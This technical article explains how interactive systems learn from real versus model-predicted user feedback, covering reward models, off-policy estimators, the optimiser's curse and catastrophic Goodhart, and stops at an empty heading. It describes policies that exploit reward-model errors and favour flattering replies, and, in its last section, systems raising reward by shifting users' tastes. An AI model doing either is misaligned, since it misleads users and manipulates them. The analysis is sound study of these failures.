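# Modelled versus observed user feedback in interactive learning systems

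## What observed and modelled feedback are

Many everyday systems learn from their users' reactions, such as which videos viewers finish, which chatbot answers get a thumbs-up and which code suggestions programmers keep. Each reaction supplies a reward, a number that the system is trained to increase. With *observed feedback*, the reward comes from a real user's reaction to something the system showed them. With *modelled feedback*, it comes from a model that predicts how a user would react. Predictions are quick and easy to obtain, even for outputs that no user has seen, but they can be wrong. Errors matter more here than in an ordinary forecast because a system that searches for outputs with high predicted rewards will also find ones whose rewards the model overestimates.

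### The learning loop

Each round of learning begins with a context *x*. For a chatbot this is the conversation so far, and for a recommender it might be the user's history and the time of day. The system then takes an action *a*, such as a reply or a list of videos. It chooses using a *policy* π, a rule, often a neural network, that picks action *a* in context *x* with probability π(*a* | *x*). The user's reaction *r* might be a click, a rating or silence, and the designers update the policy so that actions with better reactions become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that much of the work on language models treats this loop as a "contextual bandit", in which contexts arrive independently of one another and the aim is the highest average reward. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose player learns only the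 payout of the lever just pulled.

Users of real systems react only to what the system showed them, so the reward of every other action stays unknown. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives an example from machine translation. With a vocabulary of 30,000 entries and an output 100 entries long, there are 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, and the user rates one of them.

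Operators usually store these records and train on them later, because updating a live system immediately on hostile or misread feedback could make it worse. This *logged data* consists of contexts, actions and reactions collected under an earlier policy, so it reflects that policy's choices. Production language systems tend to show only their most likely output, so their logs contain no other output for the same context to compare it with.

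### From raw reactions to simulated users

The simplest reward is the user's raw reaction, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Designers often change it before the policy learns from it. The smallest change is to rescale it. Kreutzer and colleagues describe mapping five-point translation ratings onto the interval from 0 to 1, and standardising each rater's scores so that harsh and lenient raters count equally. Even rescaling affects what the policy learns, because when no reward is below zero, training can raise the probability of every output with a positive reward, including bad ones. Subtracting the running average makes below-average rewards negative, so training lowers the probability of those outputs.

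Other methods fill in missing feedback. In *Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards*, Bouneffouf, Upadhyay and Khazaeni (2020) consider cases such as a user who clicks none of the suggested links. They group similar contexts into clusters and use the clusters to estimate the missing reward.

Feedback may also be only partly observed because the user's reaction takes time. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies how to recommend podcasts that users of Spotify, the audio streaming service, will keep playing for two months. The reward is engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. Each day's listening makes that total easier to forecast, and the forecast is updated with a Bayesian filter, a statistical procedure that revises an estimate and its uncertainty with every new observation. On day ten, the estimated reward therefore combines the listening observed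 so far with a prediction for the remaining days.

Users of chatbots and coding assistants express much of their reaction in the wording of their next message. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a language model reads conversations between a company's senior engineers and their coding assistant. For each turn, it labels the engineer's reply as positive or negative about the assistant's work, rates its confidence in that label, and judges whether the engineer's verdict was fair. It labels ambiguous cases as neutral. *WildReward* (2026) looks for implicit approval in ordinary conversations and checks whether the chatbot's safety refusals were justified. Inferring approval from a follow-up message is an attempt to recover what the user felt, whereas labelling a complaint as unfair overrules the user on grounds chosen by whoever designs the label.

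A *reward model* learns from past reactions or comparisons, then scores any candidate output, whether or not anyone has seen it. A *user simulator* imitates a user over several turns and produces behaviour as well as scores. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) start from the premise that only users can observe their own experience. They infer users' goals from logs of their behaviour, then optimise the system for those inferred goals. In their design, real people take part only while the logs are being collected.

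*Feedback modification* here covers every step beyond the raw reaction, from rescaling to simulation, with modelled feedback as its fullest form. The phrase has no settled meaning in the literature. *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback* (Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy, 2020) uses the related term "modified feedback" for written comments that a model has turned into training replies. For example, when a user told a bot, "you could've said, yes the sugar cinnamon kind is my favorite", the model kept only the answer. Before training on feedback, a strong chatbot picked the right reply out of 20 in 69.9 per cent of cases. Training on the rewritten comments raised this to 76.0 per cent, while training on the original comments lowered it to 68.5. In interactive reinforcement learning, where a person coaches a learning agent, *Quantifying the Effect of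 Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead lists ways in which feedback modifies the learner, for instance through its reward function or its policy.

### Training a reward model, and a policy against it

A reward model for chatbots usually starts as a pretrained language model. Its builders replace the layer that outputs the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the network to fit human reactions. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, depends on the form of the reactions.

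For yes-or-no reactions the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. Let rᵢ be 1 if the user liked reply i and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the model's predicted probability of a like. Over n examples the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ [ rᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

A like adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. If users like one in twenty replies of some kind, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.05 for that kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model with this loss on "love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive one, so the team raised the share of loved replies in the training data to 10 per cent. This inflates the model's raw probabilities but in principle doesn't change how it ranks replies.

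When the data are choices between two replies, most builders use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each reply gets a score *s*, and the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen reply's lead grows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), not the survey of the same name, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore have no zero point, so a Bradley–Terry model can rank two replies correctly without indicating whether either was good.

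Ratings on a fixed scale keep that anchor. They may also be more consistent than pairwise comparisons, contrary to the common belief that comparing is easier than grading. In translation research that Kreutzer and colleagues review, raters agreed more on five-point ratings than on pairwise comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The policy then trains against the model's scores. It generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards replies with high scores. No user takes part. With nothing to hold it back, the policy may drift far from its starting behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty, as Liu and colleagues set out:

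maximise E[ s(x, a) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference policy, typically the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's output distribution has moved from that of π₀. It is the average of log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) over the new policy's outputs. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying each reply's probability under π₀ by exp(s/τ), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the policy that maximises this objective. A large τ keeps the policy close to π₀, and a very small τ gives almost all the probability to the top-scoring reply.

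### Model error and signal error

*Model error* is the gap between the reaction a model predicts and the reaction users would give. *Signal error* is the gap between the reaction users give and what is actually good for them, or what they want. An invented example shows the difference. A user pastes a job application letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter's second paragraph names the wrong company. The chatbot has three possible replies.

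| Reply | Predicted like rate | True like rate | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: warm praise and good wishes | 9% | 5% | Lowest: the letter goes out unchanged |
| B: a smoother rewrite that keeps the wrong name | 6% | 8% | Middle: better prose, same mistake |
| C: a short note that the company name is wrong | 2% | 3% | Highest: the user fixes the mistake |

A policy that follows the predictions sends A, and one that follows real likes sends B, but the user needs C. Collecting more likes and refitting the model would correct the predictions and move the policy from A to B. No number of likes would move it to C, because C ranks last in real likes.

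The same figures illustrate the effect of a KL penalty. Suppose the policy starts by sending each reply a third of the time, and the predicted like rate serves as the score. With τ = 0.05, the average predicted rate rises from 5.7 to 7.1 per cent and the true rate from 5.3 to 5.6. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.01, the predicted rate rises to 8.9 per cent but the true rate falls to 5.1. This is *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where a higher predicted reward still means a higher true reward. A well-chosen penalty keeps the policy away from the worst of the model error here. But the most useful reply, C, becomes less common at either setting, falling from 33 per cent of replies to 14 per cent with the stronger penalty and about 0.1 per cent with the weaker one.

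Signal error has several sources, including limits on what users can judge. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google, notes that programmers can be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand and pleased by a plausible one with a subtle fault. Other people's opinions are another source. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho) presents a formal model in which a user receives a reward and the learner sees only the user's report of it, whose bias depends partly on earlier feedback about the same option.

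A lack of user response is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of copying a chatbot's reply, which it models as Y = L × T. Y is 1 if the user copies the reply, L is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a liking. People copy good factual answers but seldom copy friendly conversation, even when they enjoyed it, so Y = 0 can mean that the user disliked the reply or that they liked it and had no inclination to copy it. A model that treats every uncopied reply as a 0 has the right labels for predicting copies, but its output is misleading as a measure of preference.

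Wang and colleagues try to recover L by estimating the preference and the inclination to act separately, and they prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the log records only the product of the two. A low copy rate could mean that users dislike a reply, or that they like it but rarely copy it. Their tests used datasets with explicit labels, from which they simulated the missing reactions, so they could check results against the true preferences, which a company with only its own logs cannot do.

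### Whose reactions the model imitates

A reward model imitates the judgements of the people who supplied its labels. In the standard method for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these people are paid annotators who compare replies under written guidelines. Han and colleagues object that annotators' judgements may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. In the letter example, a careful annotator with a checklist might well notice the wrong company name and choose C, while real users would have liked B. Annotators can correct for some signal error this way, but they can also miss things that only the user knows, such as which job the letter was for.

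The choice also affects model error. A model that predicts annotators perfectly could still mispredict users, and more annotation would not fix this because the labels come from a different population. Some developers use both sources. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, uses models of thumbs-up ratings and of continued conversation alongside a preference reward model.

Employers can check annotators' work and drop unreliable ones, while users vary in how much attention they pay. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating each user's attentiveness by showing replies from a stronger and a weaker model side by side and tracking which the user chooses. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, and careless ones should split about evenly. The method depends on the stronger model being better for that user, so someone who sincerely likes both models' replies equally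 would look careless.

A language model can also act as the judge, without any human labels. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a model's revisions made with and without the user's feedback, and found that those made with it fixed the problem significantly more often. Where the model had failed without feedback, a strong language-model judge often failed to recognise the reply that was actually corrected. Users' complaints seem to have contained information that the judge could not work out from the text.

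### Why systems model reactions at all

Observed feedback is scarce. Nam and colleagues followed 372 Google developers over nine weeks and some 36,000 conversational turns, and the developers rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6 per cent. A language model that read the sentiment of developers' next prompts found a positive or negative signal in about 8 per cent of turns. Its labels matched human labels three-quarters of the time in a hand-checked sample. This method covers roughly thirteen times as many turns as the ratings do, but it introduces model error.

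Observed feedback can also take a long time to arrive. Spotify must decide whether to recommend a new podcast during its first two months, before any 60-day listening figures exist. Asking for explicit ratings interrupts users, and policy training needs more scores than people could hardly be expected to supply. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 steps on batches of 128 over one or two days, which means more than a million scored examples. A modest number of human judgements can be enough to build a useful reward model. In the 2019 Heidelberg University blog post *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Stefan Riezler reports that a reward model built from ratings of only 800 translations improved a translation system by more than one point of BLEU, a score for similarity to human reference translations.

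The remaining reason is the risk of exploration, which is trying actions other than the one currently thought best to learn about them. For a commercial service, this means deliberately showing some customers worse outputs, which Riezler describes as prohibitive. A reward model can score untried outputs without showing them to anyone, but it has the least evidence about those outputs. Statistical estimators for logged data can limit the resulting errors by combining recorded reactions with predictions. However, Kreutzer and colleagues, who recommend learned reward estimators, wrote in 2020 that the risk of bias from replacing users' feedback with estimates, and the possible gain from removing noise, were "yet to be quantified".

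## Theory: judging and choosing policies from predicted rewards

A company would like to know how users will react to a new policy before deploying it. It usually has a log of reactions to the old policy, and perhaps a reward model trained on that log. Statisticians have worked out how to use these to estimate the new policy's average reward, and how far off the estimate is likely to be. Searching for the best action or policy is harder, because overestimates and underestimates no longer cancel out as they can in an average over a fixed set of actions.

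### Three estimates of a policy's value

Let the log hold n records, each with a context xᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reaction rᵢ. The *logging policy* μ chose the actions, taking action a in context x with probability μ(a | x). The *value* V(π) of a new policy π is the average reaction users would give if π chose the actions.

The *direct method* averages a reward model's predictions, written r̂, over the actions that the new policy would take:

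V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

Recorded reactions are used only to train the model. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, if the model's errors cancel out over the new policy's actions. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) explains that they often don't because the model is trained without reference to the new policy, so it may fit best in cases that hardly matter to that policy. The variance is usually low because, once the model is fixed, it doesn't depend on the logging probabilities or on chance variation in individual reactions.

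*Importance weighting*, also known as inverse propensity scoring, needs no reward model. It reweights the recorded reactions:

V_IW = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Each recorded reaction is weighted by π/μ, the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would take an action five times as often as the old one did, each recorded reaction to that action counts five times. The estimate is unbiased if the logging probabilities μ (the "propensities") are correct and the old policy gave some chance to every action that the new one might take. Its variance comes mainly from the ratio π/μ. When μ is much smaller than π, a few records get very large weights, and the estimate depends heavily on each of them.

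The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's prediction and uses the recorded reactions to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)) · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are right, provided the model is fitted to separate records. Its variance still depends on the ratio π/μ, but the ratio now multiplies the difference between the observed and predicted reactions instead of the whole reaction, and a good model keeps that difference small.

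### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot chooses at random between two replies to a common question, sending A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 conversations, it sends A 900 times and gets 180 likes, and sends B 100 times and gets 30 likes. The new policy would always send B, and the reward model predicts a like rate of 0.5 for B.

The direct method returns the prediction, 0.50. Importance weighting gives A's records zero weight and counts each of B's 30 likes ten times, because 1/0.1 = 10, so its estimate is 30 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.30. The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's 0.50 and corrects it by the weighted difference between the 30 likes B received in 100 showings and the 50 the model predicted, which gives 0.50 + 10 × (30 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.30.

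Dudík and colleagues derive variance formulas for all three estimators. With a single context and a true like rate of 0.3 for B, they reduce to

importance weighting: [0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1 + (0.9 / 0.1) × 0.3²] / 1,000

doubly robust: [0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1 + (0.9 / 0.1) × 0.2²] / 1,000

The square roots give standard errors of about 0.054 for importance weighting and 0.050 for the doubly robust estimator. The formulas differ only in the last squared number, which is B's true like rate in the first and the model's error in the second. A perfect model would lower the doubly robust standard error to 0.046. A model that predicted 0.9 for B would raise it to 0.073, so a bad enough reward model makes the doubly robust estimate noisier than one that uses no model. Having little data on B would raise the standard errors even more. If the old policy had sent B only once in a hundred times, they would be about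 0.17 and 0.16.

In the same example, suppose the engineers wrongly believe that the old policy sent B with probability 0.2. Importance weighting then gives 0.15, half the true value. The doubly robust estimate is still the true value, 0.30, if the reward model is correct, and 0.40 with the poor reward model. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average product of the reward model's error and the relative error in the propensities, here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When both errors are moderate, the bias is therefore smaller than either of them, but not zero.

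All three methods estimate how often users would like the reply, so they leave signal error untouched.

### How the estimators perform, and when logs are not enough

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, where the correct label for every item is known. They hid the labels and revealed only whether one randomly chosen guess per item was right, to imitate a log. The direct method's bias ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 across the datasets, while the bias of importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator never exceeded 0.007. On the largest dataset, of 20,000 handwritten or printed letters, the typical error was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for importance weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. On the two smallest, with 214 and 336 items, the direct method was closer to the truth than importance weighting despite its bias, because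 the weighted average varied widely with so few records.

The test suited importance weighting because the guesses were uniformly random with known probabilities and the reward model was a simple linear one. Dudík and colleagues concluded that their method "virtually always improves" on importance weighting. However, Jeunen and Goethals (2023) later remarked in *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* that either of the simpler methods quite often beats the doubly robust one, whose performance depends heavily on the reward model.

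*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2019) proves that, in large samples, importance weighting is more precise with logging probabilities estimated from the log than with the true ones. Suppose the chatbot happens to send B 110 times instead of 100 and gets 33 likes. Importance weighting gives 0.33 with the true probability of 0.1, and 0.30 with the observed frequency of 0.11, which corrects for the 10 extra messages. Using the observed frequency lowers the standard error from 0.054 to 0.046, the lowest that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. The paper also applies the method to logs from CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company. It estimates, without a live trial, that always choosing the best advertisement design for each kind of user would raise click rates by 10 to 15 per cent.

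These methods fail if the old policy was deterministic. Language systems often show only their most likely output, as Kreutzer and colleagues observed, so every logged output has a propensity of 1 and every other output has 0. Reweighting cannot recover reactions to outputs that nobody saw. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) encountered this problem with a system that turns English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Without usable propensities, the natural objective is the average of each logged output's reward times its probability under the new policy. If no reward is negative, this objective has the same flaw as training on raw ratings, because it makes even bad logged outputs more likely.

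Lawrence and Riezler therefore divide the average by the mean probability that the policy gives to the logged outputs. Take two logged outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0.1. The undivided average is highest when the policy gives both a probability of 1, but the divided one is highest when the poor output has a probability of 0. On a large simulated log, learning from this kind of feedback improved the system's F1 score for answer accuracy by 7.45 per cent. The division stops the policy from copying its predecessor's mistakes, but it supplies no evidence about queries that the predecessor never produced, for which only a reward model's prediction is available.

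### The optimiser's curse

So far the new policy was fixed in advance, but in practice a system compares many actions and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen action's actual reward is then lower than predicted on average, even when every prediction is unbiased.

Suppose ten replies all have a true like rate of 0.5, and a model predicts each rate with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the highest predicted rate averages 0.5 + 0.154, or about 0.65. Users will still like that reply only half the time. With 100 candidates the highest prediction averages 0.75, and with 1,000 it averages 0.82. The overestimate for the chosen reply grows with the number of candidates,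 even though the individual predictions are no less accurate.

In the general case, let b be the action with the highest true value. The winner has the highest prediction, so its prediction is at least as high as b's. Since b's prediction is unbiased, the winner's prediction is on average at least b's true value. No action has a higher true value than b, so the winner's prediction is on average at least as high as its own true value. The two averages are equal only in special cases, such as when the predictions have no errors.

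The effect shrinks only slowly as the gaps between the options' true values grow. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. With no gap between the options, the average disappointment is 0.85. With a gap of 1, the best option has the highest prediction 73 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54. It drops to 0.07 when the gap reaches 3. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. The figures in their 2006 article were much smaller, including 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of an error in the simulation.

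An inflated prediction can be costly by itself. Jeunen and Goethals give the example of an online advertiser that picks the advertisement with the highest predicted value and bids for the space accordingly. On average, it bids more than the space is worth. Users are worse off only when the errors also change which action is chosen. If all predictions are equally uncertain, the action with the highest prediction still has the highest expected reward. But if some predictions are much less certain than others, the chosen action is disproportionately likely to be one with an uncertain prediction. In a recommender, those are the items that the old policy rarely showed.

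Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It treats a very high prediction as partly luck and pulls it towards the average:

adjusted prediction = m + k · (r̂ − m), where k = v² / (v² + s²)

Here m is the average true value across actions, v is the standard deviation of those true values, and s is the standard deviation of the prediction errors. If the ten replies now differ in quality, with v = 0.1 and s = 0.1, then k is one half. The winner's raw prediction averages 0.72 and its true like rate averages 0.61. The adjusted prediction also averages 0.61, so the disappointment is gone. This works only if m, v and s are right. Jeunen and Goethals doubt that recommender engineers can ensure this, because they can check predictions only against reactions to what the old policy showed.

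### Scoring actions by a lower confidence bound

Their own proposal is more cautious. Instead of the prediction, the system ranks actions by a *lower confidence bound*, a pessimistic estimate that the true value probably exceeds:

score(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − α · s(x, a)

Now s(x, a) is the model's uncertainty about action a in context x, and α sets the degree of caution. Jeunen and Goethals illustrate this with three items and a prior expectation that about a quarter of showings lead to a click. The last column below uses one standard deviation as the margin.

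| Item | Clicks / showings | Raw click rate | Bayesian estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 2 | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 3 / 7 | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 33 / 93 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

A different item ranks first in each column. The item with the highest raw rate was shown only twice. Its Bayesian estimate is much lower, and item 2 ranks first on that measure by about one percentage point, based on seven showings. Item 3 has the highest lower bound, and its rate is known fairly precisely from the log.

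Jeunen and Goethals ran their experiments in RecoGym, which simulates shoppers who browse products and click on recommendations. They predicted clicks with ridge regression, a linear method with a simple formula for the uncertainty of each prediction. The logging policy recommended products in proportion to how often the shopper had already viewed them, mixed with a varying share of random recommendations. Because the simulator contains the true click probabilities, they could measure disappointment exactly.

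The ordinary rule recommends the product with the highest Bayesian estimate. Under every logging policy, its recommendations had a lower true click rate than the model predicted. In the hardest case, with 250 products and no random recommendations in the log, the true rate was 1.6 per cent, 5.2 percentage points below the prediction. Ranking by the lower bound instead eliminated the overestimate on average and raised the click rate by 28 per cent. In a second set of tests, the lower bound's click rate was 16 per cent higher on average across all the simulated conditions, and up to 95 per cent higher. The gains were largest with many products, small logs and little randomness.

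When the log came from purely random recommendations, the bound made no significant difference to clicks. All products then had similar amounts of data, so subtracting a similar margin from each left the ranking nearly unchanged. This supports the explanation that pessimism increases clicks by demoting products with little data. Subtracting the same constant from every prediction would remove disappointment but would not increase clicks, because the recommendations would stay the same.

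The shoppers are simulated, and the catalogues hold at most 250 products, far fewer than a large shop's. The degree of caution, set by α, is also hard to choose. Raising α always lowers the forecasts, eventually making them too low, and does not guarantee more clicks. The survey *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) also considers the need to tune α a weakness of the method. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends the lower bound from single recommendations to ranked lists.

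Methods without an explicit bound can also be pessimistic in this way. Many engineers, for example, cap the importance weights. In the chatbot example, a cap of 5 would reduce B's estimated value from 0.30 to 0.15, which is badly biased but less sensitive to a few lucky likes. Jeunen and Goethals also count KL penalties as pessimistic, because these penalties keep a new policy close to the behaviour for which data exist.

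### What caution costs in exploration

A pessimistic system learns little about the items it avoids. The true click rate of item 1 in the table might be 50 per cent, but its lower bound is 16 per cent, so the system doesn't show it. The system then gets no new reactions to the item, and the bound stays at 16 per cent.

Systems that learn continuously from live reactions often do the opposite and rank actions by an *upper* confidence bound. This optimism makes sense when feedback is quick. If the system overrates an item, it shows the item, users ignore it, and the estimate comes down, whereas an underrated item gets no such correction. A system that learns once from a fixed log gets no correction in either case, so optimism doesn't help.

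Most commercial systems fall between the two, since they retrain on new reactions after a delay. Jeunen and Goethals suggest that the right amount of pessimism should depend on the length of this delay. They cite research on music recommendation with delayed feedback, in which purely optimistic methods did worse than Thompson sampling with pessimistic starting assumptions. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw, so it still sometimes tries actions whose value is uncertain. Jeunen and Goethals consider exploration important for helping users discover new things and for fairness to suppliers of lesser-known items, and they do not recommend giving it up. They regard the question of how to balance it against caution as largely open.

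### Why the tail of the error distribution matters

The optimiser's curse makes forecasts too high, but the chosen action may still be much better than average. Whether this remains true as the search becomes more extreme depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score that a policy maximises as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. They count both limited data and human biases among the causes of X, so it covers model error and signal error together. They then ask what happens to the average of V among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises.

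A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes and financial returns are common examples. Normal distributions have *light* tails, which shrink very fast. Kwa and colleagues prove two results for errors that are independent of true value. If the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit as selection becomes more extreme. If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense) and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, this average falls back to the average of all outputs, so extreme selection achieves nothing. This second case is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

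This is because an enormous error is so improbable under a normal distribution that a very high score more often combines a fairly large error with a fairly high true value. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality, so the quality of the output is a matter of chance.

The cases diverge quickly in a numerical example. True value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have a standard deviation of about 1.7 in both columns, but those in the right-hand column follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail.

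| Score of the output | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

An output with a score of 5 is well above average in either column. With heavy-tailed errors, however, a score of 20 is a worse sign than a score of 5, so a system that stopped at moderately high scores would do better than one that kept searching for higher ones.

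A KL penalty does not remove the problem. With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, a policy that moves 1 per cent of its probability to outputs with errors above 1,000 raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Moving only 0.001 per cent to outputs with errors above a million raises the average score by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. The penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in score stays the same, and true value barely changes. With normal errors of the same spread, raising the average error by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 37. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under heavy-tailed scores, some policy achieves any given average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

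This proves that such policies exist, but ordinary training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase score and KL divergence together, which leaves room for real improvement. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two openly available reward models for language, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores for 16,000 chatbot-generated texts were roughly normally distributed. For random strings of word fragments, the smaller model's scores again looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A directed search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using that string 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible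 strings, so it cannot rule out rare extreme errors.

The theorem's guarantee for light-tailed errors also depends on the errors being independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on outputs whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. But an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a middling output with a large error than from an output whose true value is that high. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs therefore levels off instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence between error and true value explains why experiments have found true reward falling under optimisation even though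 the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

Capping the score prevents the catastrophic case. A model that predicts the probability of a like already has a cap, since it cannot output more than 1, but Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit. A cap can introduce errors if real outcomes vary enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its reward were capped. A bounded score can also still mislead, as it did above for the winning reply with a predicted like rate of 0.65.

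### Prediction errors over many rounds

Recent theory also covers systems that choose repeatedly using imperfect evaluations. In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) consider a language-model system that selects one of K ready-made configurations before each task. Each configuration pairs a prompt with a set of model parameters, and each task produces a loss between 0 and 1. They measure performance by *regret*, the system's total loss minus the lowest total loss it could have had by using a single configuration for every task.

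The selection rule, called exponential weights, makes a configuration less likely to be chosen the more loss it has accumulated. In the simplest case, the choice for one task has no effect on later tasks, and the system learns after each task how every configuration would have done. With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret over T tasks with K configurations is at most √(T ln K / 2). For 10 configurations and 10,000 tasks, this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per task, and the bound per task falls as T grows.

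Kim and colleagues show that replacing the true losses with estimates that may be off by up to εₜ on task t adds at most 2 Σ εₜ to the bound. The factor of 2 is there because the estimated loss can be too low for the configuration the system uses and too high for the best one. If εₜ stayed at 0.02, this would add 400 to the bound over the 10,000 tasks, nearly four times the original bound, and the addition per task would not shrink over a longer run. If the estimates are instead unbiased on every task, given what came before, the bound on expected regret doesn't change.

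This is consistent with the optimiser's curse, where unbiased predictions still misled, because the errors arrive at a different time. In the curse, the same noisy predictions are used both to pick the winner and to estimate its value. Here the system fixes its probabilities before each new set of errors, so errors that favoured a configuration on earlier tasks have no tendency to recur. For the same reason, a company that picks the best of ten policies on one part of its log can use another part to estimate the winner's value without selection bias. A reward model that stays fixed during training does not provide this protection, because it repeats the same error whenever the policy produces the same kind of output.

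The guarantee holds only if the evaluations cover every configuration and do not depend on which ones the system happened to deploy. Refitting a reward model on users' reactions to the system's own output breaks the second condition. Low regret also means only that the system did well relative to the options it had. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, on writing database queries, a system that could change only its prompt had less regret within its own set of candidates than a system that could also change its parameters. The prompt-only system still failed on more tasks because its candidates were weaker.

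The bounds also require that the influence of any choice fade after a limited number of tasks. Kim and colleagues show that if a system's first choice can permanently alter its environment, and nothing reveals the right choice beforehand, every learning rule has a case where its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, about half of the largest possible loss. The three estimators at the start of this section also fail to account for lasting effects, because they treat contexts and reactions as independent of the policy's earlier choices.

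## Theory: policies that can change the user

A system's choices can change its users' tastes. Someone who watches a lot of one kind of video may come to like it more. A system trained to get good reactions over weeks or months can therefore raise its reward either by serving the user's present tastes better or by shifting those tastes towards items that easily get clicks. Training on real long-run clicks rewards both, but training on predicted clicks rewards the shift only if the predictions change when the user's tastes do.

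### A ten-round example

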